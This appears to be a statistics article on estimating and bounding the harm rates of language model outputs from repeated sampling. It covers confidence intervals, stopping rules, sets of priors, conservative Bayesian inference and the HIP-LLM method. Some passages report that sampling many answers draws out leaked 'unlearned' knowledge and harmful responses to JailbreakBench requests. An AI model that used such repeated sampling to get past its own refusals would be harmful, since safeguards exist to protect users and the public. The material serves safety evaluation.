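Statisticians disagree about which to prefer, mostly because some want a 95% interval to have at least 95% coverage at every possible rate, while others want coverage near 95% on average. The first group chooses Clopper-Pearson, which *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes as often regarded as the "gold standard", but the second group finds it needlessly wide. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 runs or fewer, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. *Bias, variance,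 and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) finds that Jeffreys comes closest to the nominal level on average but has no coverage for some rates. With 100 runs, this happens for rates below 0.0005%, the lower limit of the Jeffreys interval for a zero count. Setting that limit to zero solves the problem.

The average figures understate the case for using Clopper-Pearson in a safety claim. They average over all rates from 0 to 100%, which gives little weight to the range below 5%, where harm rates usually lie and where the coverage of the other two methods dips. The upper limit also matters more than the lower one for a safety claim, and *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) shows that Wilson's one-sided limits can be too low. For prompt B, Wilson's one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.6%, yet a prompt with a harm rate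 of 2.7% would produce 100 harmless outputs 6.5% of the time, which is more than the permitted 5%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is safer and only slightly wider than Wilson's, by half a percentage point for prompt A.

### When no run is harmful

When none of the $n$ runs is harmful, the equation for the upper limit reduces to a single term. The probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$, and the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability equals the permitted error. For a two-sided 95% interval, the permitted error is 2.5% on each side, so the upper limit for prompt B is $1-0.025^{1/100}$, or 3.6%. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which gives $1-0.05^{1/100}$, or 3.0%.

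The evaluator has to choose between a one-sided limit and a two-sided interval before seeing the results. For a few years, StatPages' online calculator, *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, switched to the one-sided limit whenever the count was zero. Its author reversed the change because coverage could fall below 95%. With 100 runs and a true rate of 3%, switching this way would give coverage of 94.2%.

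The one-sided limit has a well-known shortcut. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives $n\ln(1-p)=-2.996$, and for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$. Hence

$$p_U\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule of three to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours the exact expression. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, and the limit for prompt B rises to 4.5%.

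Read the other way, the rule tells an evaluator how many runs to plan:

| One-sided 95% upper limit to support | Runs needed if none is harmful | Runs needed if one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

These are the smallest tests a model could pass, and a model whose true rate is below the limit will often fail them. If the true rate is half the limit, the chance that every run is harmless is 22%, and at a tenth of the limit it is 74%. An evaluator who expects a rate not far below the limit should plan a larger test that tolerates a few harmful outputs.

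Estimating a rate takes more runs than bounding it. A margin of one percentage point is useful for a rate of 30% but not for one of 0.1%, so for rare events the margin is better set as a fraction of the rate. To estimate a rate to within 50% of its true value, an evaluator needs about 15 harmful outputs, which takes roughly 500 runs at a rate of 3% and 15,000 at 0.1%. For much rarer harms, there are faster methods than plain sampling.

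### Per-prompt limits on real models

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, used one-sided Clopper-Pearson limits to check whether models had lost knowledge or behaviour that developers had tried to remove. In one test, they asked questions about the Harry Potter books to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget them, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. For each question, they drew 1,024 answers and computed a 99% upper limit on the probability that the next answer would leak.

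When the model always chose the most probable token, its single answer to each question suggested that it had forgotten the books. With sampling, however, the upper limit on the leak probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The upper limit is higher than the observed share by design, but with 1,024 answers the gap is small. A limit above 10% requires around 80 leaks, so the model gave the keyword in at least roughly 8% of its answers to each of those questions. Some of these may have been lucky guesses or wrong answers that happened to include the keyword, since keyword matching counts any answer that contains it.

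Scholten and colleagues also ran the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public test set, on three small open models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B) and used a classifier to judge the answers. Here too, the models looked safer when judged by their single most probable answers than by sampled ones. For the request they show in detail, the average toxicity of 1,024 sampled answers was well above that of the most probable answer on every model.

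If all 1,024 answers to a request are harmless, the 99% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.45%. That confidence applies to each request separately, so across 100 requests, one limit on average could be too low. An evaluator who wants 99% confidence in all 100 limits at once can lower the error rate allowed for each from 1% to 0.01%, which raises the limit for a request with no harmful answers to 0.90%.

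The method needs a yes-or-no verdict. For judges that give a score between 0 and 1, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that the score exceeds a threshold. Their bound holds for all thresholds at once, but it adds 4.7 percentage points to the observed share at this sample size, so it can never be below 4.7%. The researchers acknowledge that all of these limits apply only to the exact prompts tested.

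### Deciding when to stop

The guarantees so far assume that the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance, but many people watch the results come in. Nazeri and colleagues plot the Clopper-Pearson limits for one prompt as the samples accumulate. At a temperature of 0.7, no harmful output appeared and the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0, four harmful outputs appeared, and the limits jumped after each one. Someone watching such a plot will be tempted to stop when the limits suit them.

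If an evaluator stops at the first harmful output, on run $n$, and reports a rate of 1/$n$, the estimate is too high on average. For a true rate of 3%, the reported figure averages 10.8%, because early stops produce very large values. An upper limit computed from the runs before the first harmful one is still valid. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of at least $m$ harmless runs before the first harmful one is $(1-p)^m$, the expression behind the rule of three, so the limit is too low at most 5% of the time. If testing ends well before the first failure, the limit is even less likely to be too low. Decision Science News simulated upper limits for tests that stopped halfway to the first defect, and almost all of them were above the true rate.

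Stopping when the result looks good is much worse. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a harm rate is below 1% and plans 299 runs. One output is harmful, so she continues to 473 runs, the number at which a single harmful output would still support the claim. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the probability that she wrongly concludes it is below 1% under this plan is 7.6% instead of 5%. If she extends the test in the same way after a second, third and fourth harmful output, this probability rises to about 12%. With no limit on extensions, she is certain to reach the false conclusion eventually.

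Repeating the whole test has a similar effect. For a prompt with a harm rate of 3%, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 20 batches of 100 runs has no harmful responses. An evaluator who publishes only that batch will report the same result for this prompt as for prompt B.

The simplest remedy is to plan a few looks at the results and divide the permitted error among them. With five looks at 1% error each, prompt B's upper limit after 100 runs is 4.5% instead of 3.0%, and the evaluator may stop at any of the five.

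A confidence sequence allows a look after every run. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ that, with a probability of at least 95%, all contain the true rate:

$$P(p\in C_n \text{ for every } n\ge 1)\ge 0.95$$

All the intervals in the series are likely to be correct at once, so the evaluator can stop for any reason and report the latest one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that divides the permitted error $\delta$ among the looks. Look number $n$ receives $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, and these amounts add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many looks. The resulting margin is far too wide for rare harms. After 100 runs, it is 26 percentage points on either side, whether the observed share is 3% or 50%.

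A construction designed for yes-or-no outcomes does much better. For each candidate rate $p$, compare the probability of the results under $p$ with their average probability over all rates $q$ from 0 to 1. After $x$ harmful outputs in $n$ runs, keep every $p$ for which

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^x(1-q)^{n-x}\,dq}{p^x(1-p)^{n-x}}<20$$

The ratio starts at 1. If $p$ is the true rate, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which is never expected to grow. The chance that the gambler ever has 20 times the initial stake is at most 1 in 20, so the true rate stays in the interval with a probability of at least 95%, however many runs the evaluator makes. After 100 runs, the interval is 0.2% to 13% for prompt A and 0% to 7.3% for prompt B. The evaluator needs about 980 harmless runs to support an upper limit of 1%, compared with 299 if the number of runs is fixed in advance.

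Researchers have begun to use confidence sequences on language models. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies one to repeated answers to a single prompt, and stops sampling when the whole interval lies below or above the error rate that the user will accept. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to end long benchmarks early, and chooses questions using earlier models' results. Stopping early saves the most runs when the true rate is far from the acceptable one. For example, a few dozen runs, rather than thousands, are enough to identify a prompt that produces harmful answers half the time.

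### Comparing two models

Two models' intervals can overlap even when a statistical test finds evidence that their harm rates differ. Suppose the first model gives 3 harmful outputs in 100 runs of prompt A, and a second model gives 12. The Clopper-Pearson intervals overlap, at 0.6% to 8.5% for the first model and 6.4% to 20.0% for the second. But by Fisher's exact test, if the models had the same harm rate, chance would divide the 15 harmful outputs at least this unevenly only 2.9% of the time.

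The overlap misleads because it treats both estimates as likely to be far off at once, in opposite directions. If each has a standard error of $s$, two 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are $2\times1.96\,s=3.92\,s$ apart. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{s^2+s^2}=1.41\,s$, so a difference of $1.96\times1.41\,s=2.77\,s$ is significant at the 5% level. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, correctly states that the difference is significant if two 95% intervals do not overlap, but may or may not be if they do. Checking by eye whether two 84% intervals overlap approximates a 5% test, and *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure*, a medical review, used 84% intervals this way.

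It is better to compute an interval for the difference itself. Newcombe's method from 1998 builds one from the two Wilson intervals. If the observed shares are $\hat p_1>\hat p_2$ and their Wilson intervals are $[l_1,u_1]$ and $[l_2,u_2]$, the limits are

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad \hat p_1-\hat p_2+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}$$

If two models produce 12 and 3 harmful outputs in 100 runs each, the interval for the difference in their harm rates is 1.6 to 17.1 percentage points. It excludes zero, which agrees with Fisher's test, but the difference could still be trivial or very large.

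Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison. They give each model's rate a flat prior, draw many pairs of rates from the two posteriors, and look at the spread of the differences. When both models have answered the same list of questions, they recommend a paired version, since a hard question tends to be hard for both. Repeated runs of one prompt can't be paired this way, because the 17th run of one model has no connection with the 17th run of the other.

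The share of pairs in which one rate exceeds the other estimates the probability that it is higher, which a confidence interval cannot provide. The same calculation works for two prompts on one model. With flat priors, the probability that prompt A has a higher harm rate than prompt B is 94%. Fisher's test is more conservative, with a two-sided p-value of 25% for 3 against 0. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that explains why. The test matches a Bayesian comparison with priors weighted as heavily as possible against the difference. Those priors reduce the probability that prompt A is more harmful to 88%.

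## Credal estimates from a set of priors

The main reason to use a set of priors is that the choice of prior can make the estimate several times larger or smaller when a test produces few or no harmful outputs. The choice hardly matters when a test produces many, because the data then outweigh the prior.

### How much the prior matters when no run is harmful

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the next 100 runs of prompt B, which gave no harmful output in its first 100, will include a harmful one. Averaging $(1-p)^m$, the probability that $m$ further runs are all harmless, over the posterior from a uniform prior after $n$ harmless runs gives

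$$E[(1-p)^m]=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}=\frac{101}{201}$$

The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore about 50%. Under the Jeffreys prior it is 29%, and other priors push it lower still:

| Prior | Belief in a rate below 0.1% before testing | Expected rate after prompt B | Chance of harm in the next 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 0.98% | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 2% | 0.50% | 29% |
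| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 49% | 0.10% | 7% |

The seemingly neutral uniform prior gives only one chance in a thousand to a harm rate below 0.1%, which is oddly low for a model trained to refuse. Beta(0.1, 0.9) is more plausible in that respect, but it is hard to justify choosing 0.1 over 0.2 or 0.05. For prompt A, which produced three harmful outputs, the same three priors put the chance of harm in the next 100 runs between 89% and 94%.

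Different priors still give different estimates after a longer test if the planned use grows in proportion. After $n$ harmless runs, a Beta($a$, $b$) prior gives a probability of about $2^{-a}$ that the next $n$ runs are also harmless, however large $n$ is. After a million harmless runs, the uniform prior still implies a 50% chance of harm in the next million, and the Jeffreys prior 29%.

### The imprecise beta model

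In 1996 Peter Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, using the example of a bag of marbles in unknown colours. Its two-outcome case, the imprecise beta model, suits a test in which every run is either harmful or harmless. The priors are Beta($st$, $s(1-t)$), where $s$ is the number of imaginary runs that the prior is worth and $t$ is the share of them that are harmful. The analyst fixes $s$ and lets $t$ take every value between 0 and 1. After $k$ harmful outputs in $n$ runs, each prior becomes Beta($k+st$, $n-k+s(1-t)$), and the expected harm rate is

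$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}$$

This rises with $t$, so over the whole set it runs from

$$\frac{k}{n+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{k+s}{n+s}$$

Before the first run, the range is 0 to 100%, so it gives no information about the rate. After $n$ runs, the range has width $s/(n+s)$.

| Prompt | $s$ | Expected harm rate | Chance of harm in the next 100 runs | Lowest and highest ends of the 95% credible intervals |
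|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 in 100) | 1 | 3.0% to 4.0% | 88% to 94% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| A (3 in 100) | 2 | 2.9% to 4.9% | 88% to 97% | 0.6% to 9.8% |
| B (0 in 100) | 1 | 0% to 1.0% | 0% to 50% | 0% to 3.6% |
| B (0 in 100) | 2 | 0% to 2.0% | 0% to 75% | 0% to 5.4% |

For prompt B, the lower ends stay at zero until a harmful output appears, because the set includes priors that put almost all their probability on rates very close to zero. The upper ends fall as harmless runs accumulate, and with $s=1$ the upper expected rate reaches 0.1% after 999 of them.

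For two outcomes, the set with $s=1$ contains the Jeffreys prior and the set with $s=2$ contains the uniform prior, as the list of standard priors in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) implies. Each of these priors is the member of its set with $t=½$.

In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the estimate also doesn't depend on how the evaluator sorts the outputs. Suppose she uses a flat prior over four categories: dangerous instructions, harassment, leaked private data and harmless outputs. After prompt B's 100 harmless runs, the expected rate of harm of any kind is 3/104, or 2.9%. With a single category for harm, the same runs give 1/102, or 1.0%. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives an upper value of $s/(n+s)$ however many categories she uses.

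*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) argues for sets of priors from two principles. The symmetry principle says that someone who knows nothing should treat all the categories alike. The embedding principle says that the probability of an event should not depend on how the alternatives to it are listed. A single distribution can't satisfy both, because treating the categories alike gives harm a probability of 1/2 when it is one of two categories and 1/4 when it is one of four.

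The set does not express complete ignorance, because the analyst still has to choose $s$. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014), which extends the model to continuous quantities, gives this as the reason for the term "near-ignorance".

### Clopper-Pearson as a set of credible intervals

With $s=1$, the credible intervals from all the priors in the set together cover exactly the Clopper-Pearson interval for each prompt, which is 0.6% to 8.5% for prompt A and 0% to 3.6% for prompt B. This can be proved for every count.

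The Clopper-Pearson limits equal the beta quantiles that software computes. If each of $n$ runs is assigned an independent random number, uniform from 0 to 1, and counts as harmful when its number is at most $p$, then the number of harmful runs is binomial with rate $p$. At most $k$ runs are harmful exactly when the $(k+1)$th smallest number exceeds $p$, and that number has a Beta($k+1$, $n-k$) distribution. The upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer harmful runs have a probability of 2.5%, so it is the 97.5% quantile of Beta($k+1$, $n-k$). Similarly, at least $k$ runs are harmful exactly when the $k$th smallest number is at most $p$. The lower limit is the rate at which this has a probability of 2.5%, so it is the 2.5% quantile of Beta($k$, $n-k+1$).

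The second part shows that these two distributions are the extremes of the set. With $s=1$ the posteriors are Beta($k+t$, $n-k+1-t$). Take two of them, with $t_2>t_1$, and divide the density of one by that of the other:

$$\frac{f_{t_2}(p)}{f_{t_1}(p)}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{t_2-t_1}$$

The ratio rises with $p$, so raising $t$ moves belief towards higher rates, and every quantile rises with it. The lowest 2.5% quantile therefore belongs to $t\to0$, where the posterior approaches Beta($k$, $n-k+1$), and the highest 97.5% quantile belongs to $t\to1$, where it approaches Beta($k+1$, $n-k$). These are the two distributions from the first part. (If $k=0$, the posterior for $t\to0$ collapses onto zero, which is also the Clopper-Pearson lower limit.)

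An evaluator can therefore justify the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval to both frequentists and Bayesians. It covers the true rate in at least 95% of repeated studies, and it has at least 95% posterior probability under every prior in the set. The uniform prior lies outside the set, but its credible interval also always falls inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

A strong prior can put the expected rate above the upper limit of 3.6%. For example, a colleague who had just seen 10 harmful outputs in 100 runs of a closely related prompt might start from Beta(10, 90), and would still expect a rate of 5% after prompt B's harmless runs.

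### One modest belief and the worst prior that fits it

An evaluator with relevant knowledge can use it without writing down a full prior. Engineers who assess safety-critical software developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. They state one modest belief that they can justify, consider every prior consistent with it, and report the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) distinguishes this from robust Bayesian analysis, which examines the gap between the best and worst results, whereas engineers using conservative inference check only whether the worst result is acceptable.

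Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a prompt's harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000. She makes 1,000 runs, all harmless, and wants to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Write $\varepsilon$ for 1/10,000, $\theta$ for 90%, $b$ for 1/1,000 and $F$ for the prior. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the claim is

$$P(p\le b\mid \text{data})=\frac{G}{G+H},\qquad G=\int_{p\le b}(1-p)^n\,dF,\qquad H=\int_{p>b}(1-p)^n\,dF$$

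The worst prior makes $G$ as small and $H$ as large as her belief allows. Since $(1-p)^n$ falls as $p$ rises, the 90% contributes least to $G$ if all of it sits at the top of its range, at exactly 1 in 10,000. The other 10% does most damage just above 1 in 1,000. There it counts against the claim, and no other rate above 1 in 1,000 fits the harmless runs better. Hence

$$P(p\le b\mid \text{data})\;\ge\;\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}=\frac{0.9\times0.905}{0.9\times0.905+0.1\times0.368}\approx 95.7\%$$

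Anyone who shares the 90% belief must be at least about 96% confident in the claim, whatever else they think about the rate. The 96% figure is a degree of belief, not a coverage guarantee.

The number of harmless runs she needs for 95% confidence depends on the strength of the initial belief:

| Belief that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Harmless runs needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 1,000 |
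|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| No prior (one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit) | 2,995 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe. Engineers who are already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers need 69 million, while those who are 10% sure need 476 million.

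The estimate depends heavily on the belief, so the belief needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, with some caution. For language models, such a record can also count against the belief. Angell and colleagues found that 74% of the requests they put to Llama-3.1-8B drew a harmful answer within 10,000 tries. If nine in ten of those requests had harm rates of at most 1 in 10,000, the expected share drawing a harmful answer would be no more than about 67%. So an evaluator of that model could hardly claim to be 90% sure that a similar request has a rate that low.

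Even a standard prior includes many assumptions that nobody has evidence for. Salako and Muhammad kept only three facts from the uniform prior: the probabilities it assigns to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. They then calculated how many failure-free uses would justify a 99% probability that the next 46 uses go without failure. The answer is 4,602 with the full uniform prior and 46,861 with the worst prior that shares those three facts. This tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each of the three ranges.

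### When testing cannot raise the bound

If an evaluator's only prior belief is 90% confidence that the rate of harmful behavior is at most 1 in 10,000, no test can support a stricter claim. For a claim of at most 1 in 100,000, a prior that agrees with her belief can put all of the 90% just above that figure, so her guaranteed confidence is zero even after a billion harmless runs. Her guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 stays at 90%. To support a stricter claim, she needs a separate reason to believe the rate is lower.

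A single harmful output also eliminates the bound if the prior belief is only that the rate has a 90% chance of being at most 1 in 10,000. The worst prior can put that 90% on a rate of exactly zero, which one harmful output rules out. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by also setting a minimum possible rate. In the worked case, with a minimum of 1 in 100,000, one harmful output in 1,000 runs reduces the guaranteed confidence from 96% to 19%. The evaluator would need about 5,400 runs, with no further harmful output, to reach 95%.

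The same weakness affects predictions of future runs. Salako and Muhammad prove that if the prior information divides the possible rates into only two ranges, any observed failure reduces the guaranteed probability of failure-free operation to zero, however many successes accompany it. They defend the result as showing what the evidence does not rule out. A guarantee above zero requires at least three ranges, so there must be evidence both that the system is very reliable and that it is not perfect.

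When evidence is carried over from an old version of a model to a new one, more harmless runs of the old version can lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one. Suppose the old version gave only harmless outputs, and the evaluator is 95% sure that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues derive the worst case for this kind of evidence. With the beliefs of the worked example and no floor, 1,000 harmless runs of the old version guarantee 90% confidence that the new version's rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After 50,000 harmless runs, the guaranteed confidence drops to 10%.

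A clean record this long would be surprising even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so it suggests that the old version was almost perfect. The worst prior places the evaluator's 5% doubt on a near-perfect old version followed by a worse new one, so the clean record strengthens that doubt. Testing the new version directly would address this problem.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim. Suppose the evaluator starts from the same 90% belief and all 5,000 runs of a prompt are harmless. The prior that gives the highest expected rate puts the doubtful 10% at about 3 in 10,000. If she used that prior to judge whether the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, she would be 100% confident, because it puts no belief above 1 in 1,000. The guaranteed confidence is only 99.9%, so the error is small here, but it is optimistic.

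All of these results assume independent runs. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence had large effects in earlier conservative analyses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated.

### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the coin example to introduce HIP-LLM, the main attempt so far to apply sets of priors to language models, though it covers task failures and not harm. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) instead prompts models to express their own uncertainty as imprecise probabilities.

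The method arranges tasks in three levels: subdomains such as basic Python, domains such as coding, and the model as a whole.

1. For each subdomain $j$, count $C_j$ correct answers in $N_j$ tasks. The unknown success rate is $\theta_j$.
2. Treat the success rates within one domain as draws from a shared distribution, Beta($\mu\nu$, $(1-\mu)\nu$). Here $\mu$ is the domain's average success rate, and $\nu$ measures how tightly the subdomains cluster around it.
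3. Give $\mu$ a Beta($a$, $b$) prior and $\nu$ a Gamma($c$, $d$) prior, which covers all positive values.
4. Let each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ vary over an interval instead of fixing it. This creates the set of priors.
5. Compute the posterior for many combinations of the four values. Weight the subdomains and domains by their shares in the usage profile, meaning how often each kind of task occurs in real use, to get a success rate for the whole model.
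6. At every possible success rate, record the lowest and highest probability that the true rate lies below it. The two resulting curves form the envelope.

For given $\mu$ and $\nu$, the expected success rate in a subdomain is

$$\frac{C_j+\mu\nu}{N_j+\nu}$$

This is the formula of the imprecise beta model, with $\nu$ in place of $s$ and $\mu$ in place of $t$, but here results from related subdomains help determine both values. The less data a subdomain has, the more its estimate depends on data from the others.

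The intervals in step 4 are easy to get wrong. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate an assessor's belief that average reliability lies between 80% and 90% into $a$ from 8 to 18 and $b$ from 2 to 4. But these intervals allow $a=8$ with $b=4$, which gives an average of 67%, well below the assessor's range. An assessor can avoid this by setting intervals for the average and the strength of belief, then deriving $a$ and $b$ from them.

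Step 5, by contrast, may make the envelopes too narrow. The experiments sample 160 combinations per domain and at most 512 of the 25,600 possible pairs for the whole model. The extremes often lie at the corners of the intervals, which a random sample can miss.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding benchmarks (MBPP and DS-1000) and two reading benchmarks (BoolQ and RACE-H). They took the usage shares from the dataset sizes, which put 85% of the weight on reading. The bottom row below shows their reported success rates weighted by those shares.

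| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Weighted average | 80% | 68% | 81% | 81% |

The description of the envelopes contradicts these figures. On RACE-H, Haiku is lowest and GPT-4o second highest in the text, but in the table Haiku is highest and GPT-4o is lowest by a wide margin. The whole-model figures in the text are between 80% and 87% for all four models, with GPT-4o close behind Sonnet, but the table implies 68% for GPT-4o. The contradiction remains in Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' version for *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, which accepted it for publication in 2026. The ranking of the models is unusable until they resolve it.

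The sensitivity tests are more informative about the method. Changing $a$ and $b$ moves the envelope up or down, and changing $c$ and $d$ mainly makes it wider or narrower. The usage profile can matter more than any of these four parameters. Based on the table's figures, raising RACE-H's share of the reading tasks from 10% to 90% lowers Sonnet's success rate in reading by 5 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 29.

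Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on a simulated system with a known success rate of 58.6%. They compared it with three other methods: separate flat priors for each subdomain, separate priors centred on the true values, and HiBayES, a hierarchical model with a single prior. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct usage shares, these three methods gave medians of 57.8%, 58.0% and 57.5% respectively, while HIP-LLM's medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. HIP-LLM's 90% interval was 6.5 percentage points wide, compared with 5.8 for the flat priors. All the intervals contained the true value, so this test doesn't show that any method is more accurate than the others.

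The results for 19,000 tasks contain an error. With the correct usage shares, HIP-LLM's medians range from 57.8% to 58.0%, but its 90% interval starts at 58.3%. The interval should contain all the medians, because it is meant to cover the middle 90% of every posterior.

An evaluator could use the same structure for harm by counting harmful outputs instead of wrong answers, but would have to choose new priors. The experiments let $a$ and $b$ each vary from 1 to 12, which allows expected average rates from 8% to 92%. That range is sensible for exam questions but far too high for most harms.

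### Objections to sets of priors

For prompt B, the upper expected rate is 1.0% with $s=1$ and 2.0% with $s=2$, a gap as large as the one between the Jeffreys and uniform priors. Critics can fairly object here that the analyst has only replaced an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary $s$. But $s$ has a concrete meaning, as the number of runs that halves the initial range. One reason to prefer $s=1$ is that it reproduces the Clopper-Pearson interval. A smaller $s$ gives a narrower interval without the coverage guarantee.

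This defence applies only when $t$ is free to take any value. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which concerns single causes that disable several components at once, finds that $s=2$ makes estimates respond too quickly to zero counts when experts have supplied the expected rates. Suppose an expert expects a harm rate of 1%. With $s=2$, prompt B's 100 harmless runs cut the estimate to 0.02%. A prompt with a 1% harm rate would produce 100 harmless runs 37% of the time, so the expert's estimate should count for more than two runs, which requires a larger $s$.

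Letting $s$ vary as well is useful because the range then widens when the data contradict the expert. With prior expected rates from 0.5% to 1% and $s$ from 10 to 100, one harmful output in 100 runs, which agrees with the expert, gives an updated expected rate of 0.75% to 1.0%. Prompt A's three harmful outputs give 1.8% to 2.8%, a range four times as wide.

A more serious objection concerns judges that make mistakes. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) examines what an analyst can learn from near-ignorant priors about a variable observed only indirectly. Whether an output is harmful is such a variable when the judge is fallible. Suppose a judge misses one harmful output in ten and never raises a false alarm. If every output were harmful, the judge would still pass all 100 of prompt B's outputs with probability 10<sup>−100</sup>. Because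 this probability is not zero, the set includes priors concentrated so heavily near a rate of 100% that the 100 passes barely change them. The upper expected rate therefore remains 100% however many outputs the judge passes. The problem disappears with a perfect judge, because even one harmless output is impossible at a rate of 100%. If the judge also raises false alarms, the lower expected rate stays at zero for the same reason.

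The objection rules out the pure imprecise beta model, since no real judge is perfect, but it does not rule out sets of priors in general. The problem comes from a few extreme priors in the set that no evaluator believes, and adding a modest belief excludes them. In the worked example of conservative inference, using the same judge lowers the guaranteed confidence only from 95.7% to 95.3%.

Finally, a single hierarchical prior may be enough. An evaluator who has tested many prompts can use the results to estimate how harm rates vary, so there is less need to guess. The HIP-LLM simulation supports this for common failures, because the choice of prior moved the median by 0.8 points, while the interval was about 6 points wide.

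The argument is weaker for rare harms, because the data provide little information about the lowest rates. Suppose 50 prompts are run 100 times each and produce no harmful output. This result has a probability of 61% if every prompt's rate is 1 in 10,000 and 95% if every rate is 1 in 100,000, so the 5,000 runs shift the odds between the two rates by a factor of only 1.6. Over a million uses, there would be about 100 harmful outputs at the higher rate and about 10 at the lower. With a single hierarchical prior, the relative probability of the two rates would depend mostly on the prior's assumptions.

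## Combining many prompts and an uncertain mix of uses

An average harm rate over many prompts is uncertain for two reasons. The evaluator has tested only some of the prompts that people could send, and has run each of those only a limited number of times. Running the same prompts more times reduces only the second uncertainty.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose an evaluator draws $m$ prompts at random from a large population and runs each of them $k$ times. The harm rates of the prompts in the population have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. A single run of a prompt with harm rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which averages $\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2$ over the population. The variance of the observed average is then

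$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{mk}$$

The first term is the between-prompt part and the second is the within-prompt part. Miller (2024) set out this split for language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

Take a mean harm rate of 3% and a between-prompt standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A spread this wide arises if, for example, one prompt in twelve is harmful in 36% of runs and the others never are. With 100 prompts and 10 runs of each, the standard error is

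$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{100}+\frac{0.0291-0.01}{1000}}\approx 1.09\text{ points}$$

The same 1,000 runs give very different precision when the evaluator divides them differently:

| Design | Standard error for the population of prompts | Standard error for the tested prompts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 0.54 points | 0.44 points |
| 500 prompts, 2 runs each | 0.63 points | 0.44 points |
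| 100 prompts, 10 runs each | 1.09 points | 0.44 points |
| 20 prompts, 50 runs each | 2.28 points | 0.44 points |

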